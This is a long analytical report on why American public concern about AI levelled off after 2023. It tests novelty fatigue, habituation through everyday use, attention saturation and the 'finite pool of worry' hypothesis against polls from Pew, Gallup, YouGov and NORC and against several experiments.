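| Driving cars | 16 | 54 | 23 | 42 |
| Conducting therapy | 11 | 58 | 16 | 51 |

Across the ten tasks that YouGov asked about for both 2025 and 2035, the share of people who thought AI would be better than professionals was only about ten points higher for 2035. Translation was the only one of these tasks where a majority expected AI to be better. People who expect so little progress could still be surprised repeatedly.

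In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 51% of adults said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% said about as fast, and 8% said not as fast. If people had forecast AI's progress well, about as many would have found it slower than expected as faster, and the gap is too large to be due to chance.

This counts against the idea that most people had seen the advances coming, but it doesn't rule out the updating explanation. Quinnipiac's question gives no starting date, so the imaginary person in the example could truthfully answer "faster" because of ChatGPT alone, even if nothing since had surprised them. The poll also came after the long flat period, at a time when views of AI were getting worse, and Quinnipiac has no earlier reading to compare it with. Many of those who chose "faster" may have been surprised in 2025 or early 2026 rather than in 2024.

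Surprise isn't very closely related to concern, either. Women were more likely than men both to find progress faster than expected (56% to 45%) and to be very concerned (44% to 32%), which fits the idea that surprise leads to worry. But about the same share of Republicans and independents found progress faster than expected (51% and 50%), while 28% of Republicans and 42% of independents were very concerned.

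A month earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. These answers are weak evidence of how surprised people were, because someone can predict the pace correctly and still think it is too fast.

### Were people tired of new models?

Novelty fatigue means that people react less to each new release because it resembles earlier ones. It is similar to the updating explanation, but the two predict different reactions to an unexpected release. Under the updating explanation, another release with a likelihood ratio of nine, as in the example, would shift beliefs as much as the evidence warrants, whenever it came. A fatigued public would react less than it did to an equally big surprise in 2022, even while agreeing that the new system was impressive.

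| Why concern stayed flat | What people would say about a release | Effect of telling people about it | Reaction to another surprise as big as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| They did not notice | "I haven't heard of it" | Concern rises | As strong as before, if the news reaches them |
| They expected it | "It's about what I expected" | Little change | As strong as before |
| Novelty fatigue | "It's impressive, but I've seen this sort of thing" | Little change | Weaker than before |

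If fatigue is the cause, reactions should also be weakest when similar releases come in quick succession, and should recover after a pause or when a system does something different in kind. Neither of the other explanations predicts that a pause alone would make a difference.

There is little direct evidence of fatigue. Interest in AI was not fading. In early 2025, Ipsos' *Where Americans stand on AI* concluded that interest and use had held up, unlike the earlier enthusiasm for the metaverse, and the South Carolina tracker shows that Americans searched Google for ChatGPT more than for Facebook at times in 2025. But people can stay interested in AI, or search for a tool because they use it at work, and still be unimpressed by the next announcement. These findings also don't show whether people had attention to spare for more AI news.

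Reactions to AI video show little sign of wearing off. The press had known about Sora for over a year when Veo 3 appeared, but strong concern about deepfakes in YouGov's polls was, if anything, slightly higher in June 2025, after Veo 3's release, than in March. That October, after Sora 2, Copyleaks found that 53% of respondents were extremely concerned and 30% somewhat concerned that such tools could create fake or misleading videos. The two surveys can't be read as a trend because their wording and answer options differ, but concern was still very high at the third or fourth round of realistic video.

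This is weak evidence, because people may worry about deepfakes for reasons that have little to do with any new model, such as a scam or a faked political advertisement. A real test would be to ask the same people after each major release whether they had heard of it, whether it was better than they expected, and how worried they were. If fatigue had set in, people would be less worried after later releases than after earlier ones that had surprised them equally.

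Repeating existing studies of online reactions with newer AI systems could help show whether each one surprised people less. *‘Sora is incredible and scary’* analysed 292 comments under popular posts about Sora and related disputes. These could be compared with comments on posts about Veo 3 or Sora 2. People who comment on such posts have already noticed the system, so a drop in surprise could not be put down to people missing the newer releases. The comparison would not show how the wider public felt.

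### What happened when researchers told people that advanced AI was near?

Survey experiments can avoid the problem of who noticed what, because the researchers decide what people are told. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts predicted "transformative AI" would put jobs at risk, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, received no timeline.

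According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the texts described how machine learning and robotics could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how confident they were, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as limits on automation.

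People who read that advanced AI could arrive within two years were not significantly more worried about job loss than those who read that it was 36 years away, nor were they more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The university's article says at one point that shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious", but the paper's abstract reports no such effect. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups combined were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group was, but they found no change in policy views.

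Of the three dates, only 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that this was worry about losing work within the next decade, which is rather strange, because a forecast for 2060 ought to reassure people about the next ten years. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found the distant date more believable. In the terms of the example above, a forecast that people don't believe has a likelihood ratio close to one, so it barely changes what they expect.

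Chance is also a plausible explanation. With three separate comparisons, the probability that at least one looks significant by luck is roughly one in seven. Although the 2060 group differed significantly from the control group and the 2026 group did not, the 2060 and 2026 groups didn't differ significantly from each other.

The experiment could have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations or more between two groups. That difference is small by the standards of survey research, so a near date is unlikely to cause anything like the alarm that Menon and Zhang were looking for.

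In the combined result, reading that experts expected AI to replace many kinds of workers raised concern about unemployment, so more than a year after ChatGPT's release, at least some people had not taken this in. That supports the view that concern would have been somewhat higher if more people had followed the subject. But giving a near date did not raise concern further, even though most of the participants presumably did not expect AI to transform work by 2026. Telling people about fast progress is evidently not enough to make them feel that it is happening.

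Reading a paragraph, however, is a much weaker stimulus than talking with a capable machine, and the experiment measured worry about jobs, not about AI in general. It also can't show whether participants disbelieved the warning or were tired of such warnings, since they may have read many before.

Information that people find credible can change how concerned they are about automation. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) surveyed people in the United States and Germany and gave some of them scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. Most respondents saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment before this, and the findings made those who received them less concerned. How much they responded depended on their earlier beliefs about the future of work, as we would expect if they were weighing the new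 evidence against those beliefs.

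## Did everyday use make AI seem less dangerous?

Using AI probably makes people a little less afraid of it, but too few Americans were using it in 2023 and 2024 for this to explain why concern stopped rising. Pew found that 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023 and 23% in 2024. In a British experiment, people who worked with ChatGPT became 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a threat or to want limits on it. An effect of that size on an extra 5% of adults would move a national figure by at most half a point. The effect also doesn't seem to extend to fears about jobs, because workers who use AI are more likely than others to expect to lose their jobs to it.

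Rethink Priorities suggested in 2025 that worry was tapering off because AI had become normal. Unlike novelty fatigue, this habituation involves the AI people already use, so it could affect someone who never reads about new models.

### How contact could wear fear down

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they meet repeatedly without harm. Someone who moves next to a railway line wakes up when the first few trains pass and later sleeps through them. Similarly, a person who has heard alarming things about AI might try a chatbot, get a usable recipe, and after a few months no longer find the chatbot strange. If a pollster then asked how they felt about AI, they would think of the chatbot and give a calmer answer than they would have before.

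The last step is the doubtful one, because pollsters ask about AI in general, not about the chatbot. In 1966, the psychologists Richard Thompson and William Spencer listed the common features of habituation, drawing largely on experiments with simple reflexes in animals. A response fades quickly if the stimulus is mild, may hardly fade if the stimulus is strong, and returns after a sudden shock. Getting used to one stimulus also weakens the response to similar stimuli more than to different ones, so getting used to a chatbot may do little to reduce someone's fear of autonomous weapons.

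The psychologist Paul Slovic's research on how people judge danger supports the same conclusion. *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on many qualities. The ratings fell into two main clusters. "Dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, while "unknown" covers those that seem new, hard to observe and poorly understood. Using AI should make it seem less unknown. But Slovic found that the public's sense of risk depended mostly on dread, and using AI to write emails for a year without harm doesn't show that it can't cause a catastrophe.

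Nuclear power is the obvious example of a hazard that people didn't get used to. *The Psychology of risk*, an overview of this research, describes how people in industrial countries became more concerned about risk even as life grew safer and healthier. Nuclear and chemical technologies became so stigmatized that it was very hard to find sites for radioactive waste or incinerators.

Countries do seem to get used to some technologies, though. *Risk Perception and Technological Development at a Societal Level* (Lima, Barnett and Vala, 2005) compared 25 countries using a survey from 2000 about environmental threats. People saw less threat from technologies that were already common in their country, but more from those that were spreading fast. They saw the most threat where a technology was still rare but had recently grown a lot, which is a fair description of AI in 2023 and 2024.

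If getting used to AI held concern down after 2023, concern should have fallen as use spread, most of all among the heaviest users. It should also have risen again after a harmful surprise, such as a serious accident or a wave of layoffs.

### Use grew fastest after concern had levelled off

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report Pew's figures on ChatGPT, which the table sets beside two measures of opinion.

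| % of US adults | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have used ChatGPT (Pew) | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |

The timing doesn't fit the idea that everyday use made AI seem less dangerous. Perceived harm fell by nine points in the year when use grew by only five. It then did not change while use grew by 11 points, and rose by eight points while use grew by another ten. Other things also affected opinion, so these figures don't rule out a calming effect from use, but any such effect was too weak to show up nationally.

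The last change in the ChatGPT series is less certain than the others because Pew's 2026 question also covered other chatbots. Pew's figure for use of any chatbot rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though the wording of that question changed too. By then, about a quarter of adults used a chatbot every day. Many more encountered AI without seeking it out, since 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results.

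Other pollsters found similar growth. Quinnipiac University (2026) reports that the share of adults who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which used a probability-based panel, found that the share of adults who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* describes an opt-in survey in which 72% of respondents had used at least one major AI tool by the summer of 2026, up from 50% in late 2024.

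People used AI more but didn't feel that it affected them more. In both of Quinnipiac's surveys, 21% said it affected their day-to-day life "a lot", and the share who said "not at all" rose from 14% to 17%. People may have grown so used to AI that they stopped noticing it, but it is equally possible that most of the new use was trivial. Either way, they didn't become more positive about it. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, though some of that increase probably came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell by seven points.

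Young adults fit the theory worst. In NORC's surveys, the share of people aged 18 to 29 who used AI in their personal lives rose from 54% to 73% between April and November 2025, the highest of any age group. Gallup found that the share of that age group who thought AI did more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Because the increase was spread over two years and began while national opinion was flat, a harmful surprise seems less likely to explain it than it would a sudden jump.

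Gallup also found that 70% of Americans considered themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024. But when Rutgers researchers asked people to judge 12 statements about AI, the average score was 48%. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Feeling knowledgeable may still be enough for habituation, since Slovic's "unknown" cluster is about how well people think they understand a hazard. However, both this feeling and negative views grew in every age group.

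The differences between countries don't suggest that people worry less about AI as they get used to it, either. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that about 40% or more of workers used generative AI in the United States, Ireland, Britain and Australia, compared with less than 25% in Japan. On Ipsos's question, people in the first four countries were far more nervous about AI than people in Japan, though five countries are too few to support a firm conclusion.

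### Users see more good in AI, but they aren't always less worried

People who use AI a lot are much more hopeful about its effect on society. In June 2025, 51% of those who used it at least weekly told YouGov that the effect would be positive, and 27% said it would be negative. The published totals imply that about 56% of everyone else expected a negative effect. On questions that mention only danger or worry, frequent users are as concerned as everyone else, or more so.

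| Question | Frequent users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Negative effect on society (YouGov, June 2025) | 27% of weekly users | About 56% of all others |
| AI will make society worse (NORC, November 2025) | 31% of daily users | 65% of people who never use it |
| Mostly or entirely negative effects on society (YouGov, March 2026) | 26% of regular users | 60–62% of people who have never used it |
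| Worried about AI (Rutgers, July 2026) | 48% of daily users | 50% of all adults |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov, April 2023) | 63% of those who use it somewhat or very often | 37% of people who never use it |

A likely reason is that the questions about society ask people to weigh good against harm. Someone who finds AI useful every day sees more good in it, and can answer "positive" while worrying as much as anyone else. Pew's question also asks for a balance, so if this is right, the spread of AI should have lowered its figure, if anything.

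In YouGov's March 2026 poll, 51% of occasional users expected negative effects from AI, which put them much closer to non-users than to regular users. People who had seen AI used but never tried it were no less negative (62%) than people who had neither used it nor seen it used (60%). If familiarity alone made people less fearful, those who had seen it used should have been less negative.

The extinction result is the hardest to explain by habituation, but it is also the oldest. Age probably explains part of the gap, since young people were more likely to use AI, and 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Age can't easily explain all of it, because frequent users were slightly more likely to be concerned than under-30s. Frequent users also weren't simply more anxious about everything, since they were no more concerned about nuclear weapons ending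 humanity than people who never used AI (70% and 69%). But people who used AI tools often in April 2023 were early adopters, and many had probably been reading about AI's dangers. They may not have much in common with the people who use it often now.

### Does use calm people, or do calm people use AI?

None of these comparisons can show whether using AI changed anyone's mind. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), which analyses a Pew survey, points out that a survey taken at one time can't distinguish an effect of AI use on attitudes from an effect of attitudes on who takes up AI. Some researchers start from the second possibility. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), for example, uses British government surveys to examine whether women's lower use of AI is linked to a greater sense of its risks to society.

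A made-up example shows how large a gap in worry can appear between people who use AI and people who don't, even when use has no effect. In a group of 100 people, 50 are calm about AI and 50 are worried, and nobody ever changes their mind. In the first year, 30 of the calm people use AI but only ten of the worried ones do. A year later, ten more from each group have started using it.

| | Users: calm | Users: worried | Share of users worried | Non-users: calm | Non-users: worried | Share of non-users worried |
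|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 30 | 10 | 25% | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Second year | 40 | 20 | 33% | 10 | 30 | 75% |

In the first year, non-users are 42 percentage points more likely to be worried than users, a wider gap than NORC found between people who never use AI and daily users. In the second year, the worried share rises in both groups, even though half the population is worried in both years. This happens because the new users are more worried than the existing users were, but less worried than the people who still don't use AI. So even a trend among users can mislead, because the group's members change.

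NORC found that the share of people expecting AI to make society worse rose by four to seven points between August and November 2025 among weekly users, occasional users and those who never used it, and fell by three points among daily users. None of these changes was statistically significant. They are about what chance and a changing mix of respondents would produce, and there is no sign that users were becoming less worried.

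An experiment avoids this problem by assigning AI use at random. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). All did three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered the same questions about AI and their jobs.

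The ChatGPT group was 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as beneficial, both to people like themselves and in general. It was also 7 to 10 points less likely to agree that AI "poses a serious threat to humanity" or that the government should limit some of its uses. The researchers had expected this group to have a worse opinion of AI after the study.

This is the best evidence that using AI reduces fear of it, though it doesn't quite show habituation, which needs repeated contact. The whole survey typically took 28 minutes, and people gave their opinions straight after the tasks, so they may just have been pleased with a tool that had saved them some work. Nobody checked whether the effect lasted. But most participants had already used ChatGPT, so the effect on complete beginners could be larger.

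How much everyday use changes national opinion depends on how many people start using AI. From 2023 to 2025, the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT grew by 16 points. If each new user became ten points less likely to see AI as a threat, the share of all Americans who see it that way would fall by 0.16 × 10 = 1.6 points. If each became twenty points less likely, the share would fall by about three points.

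NORC's figures allow a more generous estimate, which assumes that use explains the whole difference in views between users and non-users. If each group's views stayed as they were in August 2025 and only the groups' sizes changed, the growth in use from April to November would lower the share of adults expecting AI to make society worse by just under three points. The real effect was probably smaller, because use grew unusually fast in those seven months and some of the difference surely comes from who chooses to use AI. Everyday use could therefore have hidden only a small rise in concern.

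### What happens when researchers follow the same people?

Few studies follow people as they get used to AI, and most are small. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed the same 114 people three times over more than a year. They reported growing dependence on AI, while their average score for negative attitudes towards it fell from 3.45 to 3.17 and their average score for positive attitudes fell from 3.84 to 3.65. The fall in negative attitudes was half the standard deviation of the individual changes. If those changes followed a bell curve, about seven in ten people became less negative.

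Habituation should produce this kind of fading. It would barely show up in answers to Pew's question, which measures only the balance between concern and excitement.

The study still only weakly supports habituation as an explanation of the plateau. All of the fading came between the second and third surveys, while negative attitudes rose slightly between the first and second. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use AI, so something else that happened in those months could have caused the change. Everyday worry about AI also seems to have risen at first among Americans in general, when habituation should have lowered it. Rethink Priorities found a modest increase between 2023 and the summer of 2024.

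In the Netherlands, there may have been little alarm for everyday use to reduce. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* tracked a Dutch sample after ChatGPT came out to see whether views of its effect on society became more negative. People quickly became aware of ChatGPT, but the researchers found no clear sign of a panic.

A larger American panel could eventually give a better answer. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, describes six surveys of the same people, about two months apart, between September 2024 and July 2025. That covers most of the second year of the plateau. *From Creepiness to Delegation*, a conference talk by Ehrhardt based on this panel, describes a plan to compare each person's answers with their own average over the year. This would remove the effect of lasting differences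 between people, such as an anxious temperament, and show whether someone trusts their favourite AI more after a period when it seemed less creepy than usual.

No results on creepiness or fear appear to be public yet. The panel shrank from 1,007 people to 434. If those who disliked AI were more likely to drop out, the people left at the end would look calmer than the original group, even if nobody's views had changed. Comparing each person's answers only with their own earlier ones helps with this, but the findings would still mainly describe those who stayed.

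### A harmless tool and a threatened job

The idea that everyday use makes AI seem less dangerous fails most clearly for fear of losing a job. Hartley and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. Those who used generative AI at work put the chance of losing their job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% among those who didn't. Estimates also rose with hours of use, even among people of similar backgrounds in the same broad occupation. Ten extra hours a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher.

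The typical user spent only five hours a week with AI, which at that rate would account for less than two of the seven points between users and non-users. Much of the gap may therefore reflect the kinds of jobs users have. What people used AI for also mattered. Nearly half of the less fearful users had it help with writing, compared with about a third of the more fearful ones, who were more likely to use it for things like programming, mathematics and designing technology. Hartley and colleagues suggest that workers learn what AI can replace by watching it do central parts of their job. Habituation requires repeated contact to be harmless, and for those workers it isn't, because each success is a small sign that AI could replace them.

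Gallup has followed the same workers for longer. In *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, Makridis reports on four survey waves between 2023 and early 2026. In most of them, people who used AI at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as infrequent users to think their job was very likely to disappear within five years. The gap was widest in 2024, at 6.7 points. *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears* (Makridis, 2026), the paper behind that article, links frequent use to a risk estimate about 3 to 12.9 points higher, depending on the statistical model. The difference was much smaller among workers who felt respected or thought their employer cared about their wellbeing.

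Following the same worker over time rules out explanations based on personality, but not those based on events. A company that brings in AI while cutting staff would increase both use and fear among its workers. Someone who already fears losing their job might also start using AI to keep it.

Not every survey finds that users are more worried about work. Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports that workers who don't use AI were 18 points more likely than users to be concerned about its effect on their own careers. The surveys may conflict because they asked different questions. When people are asked whether AI threatens their career, they can answer from their general attitude to AI, which is worse among non-users. When they are asked for the chance of losing their job within two or five years, they have to make a forecast, and users may have more reason to take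 job loss seriously.

In the British experiment, using ChatGPT had no effect on the average fear of losing a job. But among people without a university degree, the share who thought they would probably lose their job because of poor technology skills, or to someone with better skills, rose from 6% to 14%. Among graduates it fell from 11% to 8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Haslberger and colleagues tested many such subgroups, so these results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

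Beyond jobs, people seem to judge AI tools separately from AI's effect on the world. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% felt worried about their potential risks, so at least 47% felt both. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of Americans thought chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% thought they hurt it, but 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society. In the Rutgers survey, 27% of adults used AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on things like hiring, loans or parole.

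This fits Slovic's distinction. Using a chatbot makes AI more familiar, but people's greatest fears are about losing control over their work, their information or, in the extreme case, the future of humanity. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* found a similar pattern among 558 people. Those who had used AI for six years or more showed less general fear of technology than those who had used it for a year or less, but more fear of machines revolting against people. However, people who started using AI that early were not typical users, and may have been worried about it from the start.

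It is still unclear whether everyday use reduces fear of extinction. The experiment suggests that it does, at least right after a short session with ChatGPT, but the American poll from April 2023 found that frequent users were more afraid. Both date from the first months after GPT-4's release, when few people used AI regularly, and no newer comparison of users and non-users on this question appears to have been published.

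## Had AI already taken all the attention and worry people would give it?

AI had probably not taken all the attention and worry people would give it. By June 2025, 95% of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, but the share who had heard a lot was still growing. Newspapers were also printing more articles that mentioned AI together with risk. Studies from the COVID-19 pandemic suggest that a new threat takes attention away from older ones without making people less worried about them. That could help explain why almost nobody names AI as the country's most important problem, but not why concern stayed flat when pollsters asked about AI directly.

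Attention saturation occurs when people or the media already give an issue as much attention as they ever will, however much more happens. It could have stopped concern about AI from rising in three ways. Nearly everyone may already have heard of AI, leaving almost no one to be alarmed by learning of it for the first time. News organisations may have had no room for more stories about its risks. Or people may have a limited capacity for worry, and inflation, wars and the 2024 presidential election may already have filled it.

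### Was there anyone left to tell?

The table shows Pew Research Center's figures on awareness, from Gottfried and colleagues, next to its figures on concern, from *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026).

| % of US adults | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have heard a lot about AI | 26 | 33 | 40 | 47 | 48 |
| Have heard a little | 59 | 56 | 53 | 48 | 48 |
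| Have heard at least a little (total) | 85 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 96 |
| More concerned than excited | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |

People hearing of AI for the first time can't explain most of the 14-point jump in concern between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The share who had heard at least a little about AI grew by five points, so even if all of these newcomers had become mostly concerned, they would have added only five points. The rest must have come from people who already knew about AI, and many of them still weren't mostly concerned in 2023. Concern could therefore have kept rising even with few newcomers.

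The share of people who had heard a lot about AI also rose by 14 points between 2023 and 2025, and USC found similar growth in the eight months to July 2025. Concern didn't rise along with awareness, so the plateau can't be explained by people no longer hearing more about AI.

Hearing more about AI may even have lowered Pew's concern figure slightly. In 2023, people who had heard a lot about AI were 11 points less likely to be mostly concerned than people who had heard a little. If 14% of adults moved from the second group to the first and took on its views, the national figure would fall by 0.14 × 11 = 1.5 points, close to the two-point fall Pew recorded from 2023 to 2025. But the two groups also differ in age and education, so hearing more about AI probably explains only part of the gap.

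The top answer on Pew's scale is "a lot", which is vague. Someone who followed AI closely in 2023 and twice as closely in 2025 would have said "a lot" both times. Pew's question shows that more people were following AI closely, but not whether those who already did could have followed it more closely.

Comparing age groups is a better test. In June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, up from a third in 2022. Among those aged 65 and over, the share was 32%, up only 13 points. If people had run out of attention for AI, concern should have stalled first among the young. Instead, their concern rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Attention had much more room to grow among older people, yet their concern was 59% in both years.

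### Did the news run out of room for AI risk?

The best long count of news about AI risk covers only the *Wall Street Journal*. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) searched about 387,000 of the newspaper's articles for those containing at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 words for risk, such as "danger", "threat" or "fear". The share with both rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with a particularly sharp increase after 2022. If the newspaper published about the same number of articles each year, roughly 3,000 articles had both in 2025, or eight a day.

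That suggests the newspaper had not run out of attention for AI's dangers, but the search also counts articles that mention AI in one paragraph and an unrelated danger in another. Shen sorted the articles into 18 topics and checked 20 leading examples of each for real discussion of harm from AI. Shen dropped the four topics with three or fewer such articles and kept the other 14, which needed only five out of 20 to qualify. Business journalists also write about risk and uncertainty all the time, so the count would have risen as AI coverage grew even if they had become no more interested in AI's dangers.

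*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news from before and after ChatGPT's release, using software to find language about danger, such as somebody giving a warning or being at risk. The share of AI articles with such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share containing a warning tripled, so AI coverage as a whole became more focused on danger. But the study measured only the change that came with ChatGPT, and the share could have fallen again during the plateau.

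Most of this coverage was about harms other than extinction. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms in freely available articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and found that social, economic and environmental harms were the most common. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about social, economic and environmental harm. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found threats to human existence in no more than 9% of articles in any region, compared with around half for risks to society. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that in Sweden, articles about short-term risks increased much more after ChatGPT's release than articles about long-term ones.

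Coverage of AI extinction risk may well have fallen after 2023. That year, for the first time, newspaper articles containing the word "apocalypse" touched on AI more often than on nuclear war, according to a count in The Conversation. In Techdirt's *2024*, a critic of extinction warnings writes that an "AI panic" became mainstream in 2023 and provoked a backlash the next year. No published year-by-year count appears to exist that would confirm a fall. A smaller share of AI news wouldn't prove one, because if AI coverage doubled, the number of extinction stories would fall only if their share dropped by more than half.

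If extinction stories did become rarer, that would fit the fall in fear of extinction that YouGov found up to December 2024. But it would mean that journalists had moved on to other subjects and could move back, not that they had reached a limit.

Search data don't show a limit either. According to USC, Google searches worldwide for "artificial intelligence" and "ChatGPT" were still increasing in the summer of 2025. Those searches partly reflect people using AI, so searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" are a better guide to worry. They were growing in 2025 too, though they jumped in early June and dropped back at the start of August for no obvious reason.

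A later event suggests that the public had plenty of attention left to give. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted a public warning, which Fortune (2026) reports passed 100 million views within days. A nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Views of a single post depend heavily on luck and on a website's algorithms, and the announcement of another resignation from Anthropic, in February 2026, drew only about a million in its first 48 hours. Still, an audience 16 times as large as Leike's is hard to explain if the public had already given AI all the attention it would.

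### Can people worry about only so much?

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that more worry about one threat leaves less for the others. In its strictest form, the total is fixed:

worry about AI + worry about prices + worry about war + … = constant.

If worry about prices goes up, worry about something else has to fall by the same amount. AI could become more alarming every year without anyone worrying about it more, as long as other problems were getting worse too.

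The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who wrote about it in 1991. It became well known through research on climate change. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, used it to warn campaigners that frightening people about global warming might make them less concerned about other risks.

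Weber's main evidence was an experiment with farmers in Argentina. They faced the same decisions about crops in two scenarios, the second of which added a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. In each scenario, they rated their worry about politics, weather and climate, the cost of supplies, and crop prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, they worried more about the climate, as expected, but less about politics, although nothing political had changed.

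In both scenarios, the farmers who worried most about politics tended to worry least about the climate. The correlations were −0.50 and −0.47, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings and 0 no relationship. These negative correlations are surprising because anxious people usually worry more about everything, which should push the correlation above zero. But the farmers were rating a short list of risks to the same farm, so some may have marked politics down just to show that the weather now mattered more.

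### What happened to climate concern during the pandemic?

COVID-19 provided a much larger test. If worry is limited, the pandemic should have made people less worried about climate change. If only attention is limited, people would have talked and read less about the climate but told pollsters they were as worried as before. Worry might also spread, so that people frightened by one threat become more sensitive to others.

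| When a new threat appears | Attention to an older threat | Worry about it when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Worry is limited | Falls | Falls |
| Only attention is limited | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Worry spreads | May fall | Rises |

The clearest British evidence comes from *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still under fairly strict lockdown. Of four measures of how serious people thought climate change was, three did not change significantly. The fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. In the second survey, 55% said climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than COVID-19, and 33% said the opposite.

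People did pay less attention to the climate, however. Evensen and colleagues also collected about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as worry about COVID-19 and attention to it increased in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change decreased but worry about climate change did not. The researchers included Weber, who had done much to popularise the hypothesis. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

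*A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), an earlier summary of the project, describes data from six cities, including about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about COVID-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too. Climate change and terrorism lost attention, while the economy and unemployment, which the pandemic obviously affected, gained it.

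War doesn't seem to reduce people's worry about other things either. In *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (2025), Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44% of those it had affected least. The gap remained after allowing for age, sex and region. But this was a single survey, and people who choose the most extreme answer to one question may simply be more inclined to do so on the next.

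Other studies support the hypothesis. Błaszczyk and Dyczek list research from Britain and the United States in which concern about climate change fell during the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, and a Norwegian study that found a small fall during the pandemic. The recession results are the most relevant to AI, because the economy has been its main competitor for public concern. But there is another possible explanation for them. People who are short of money may play down climate change because they don't want to pay for policies to prevent it, even if they have plenty of worry left.

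### What does this imply for AI?

If people have a limited amount of worry, concern about AI should have been lowest when other news was most intense. Pew ran its 2024 survey in mid-August, less than three months before the presidential election, and found 51% of people concerned, a figure between those from the summers before and after. The campaign therefore made no visible difference to Pew's figure, although YouGov found less concern on several questions just after the vote.

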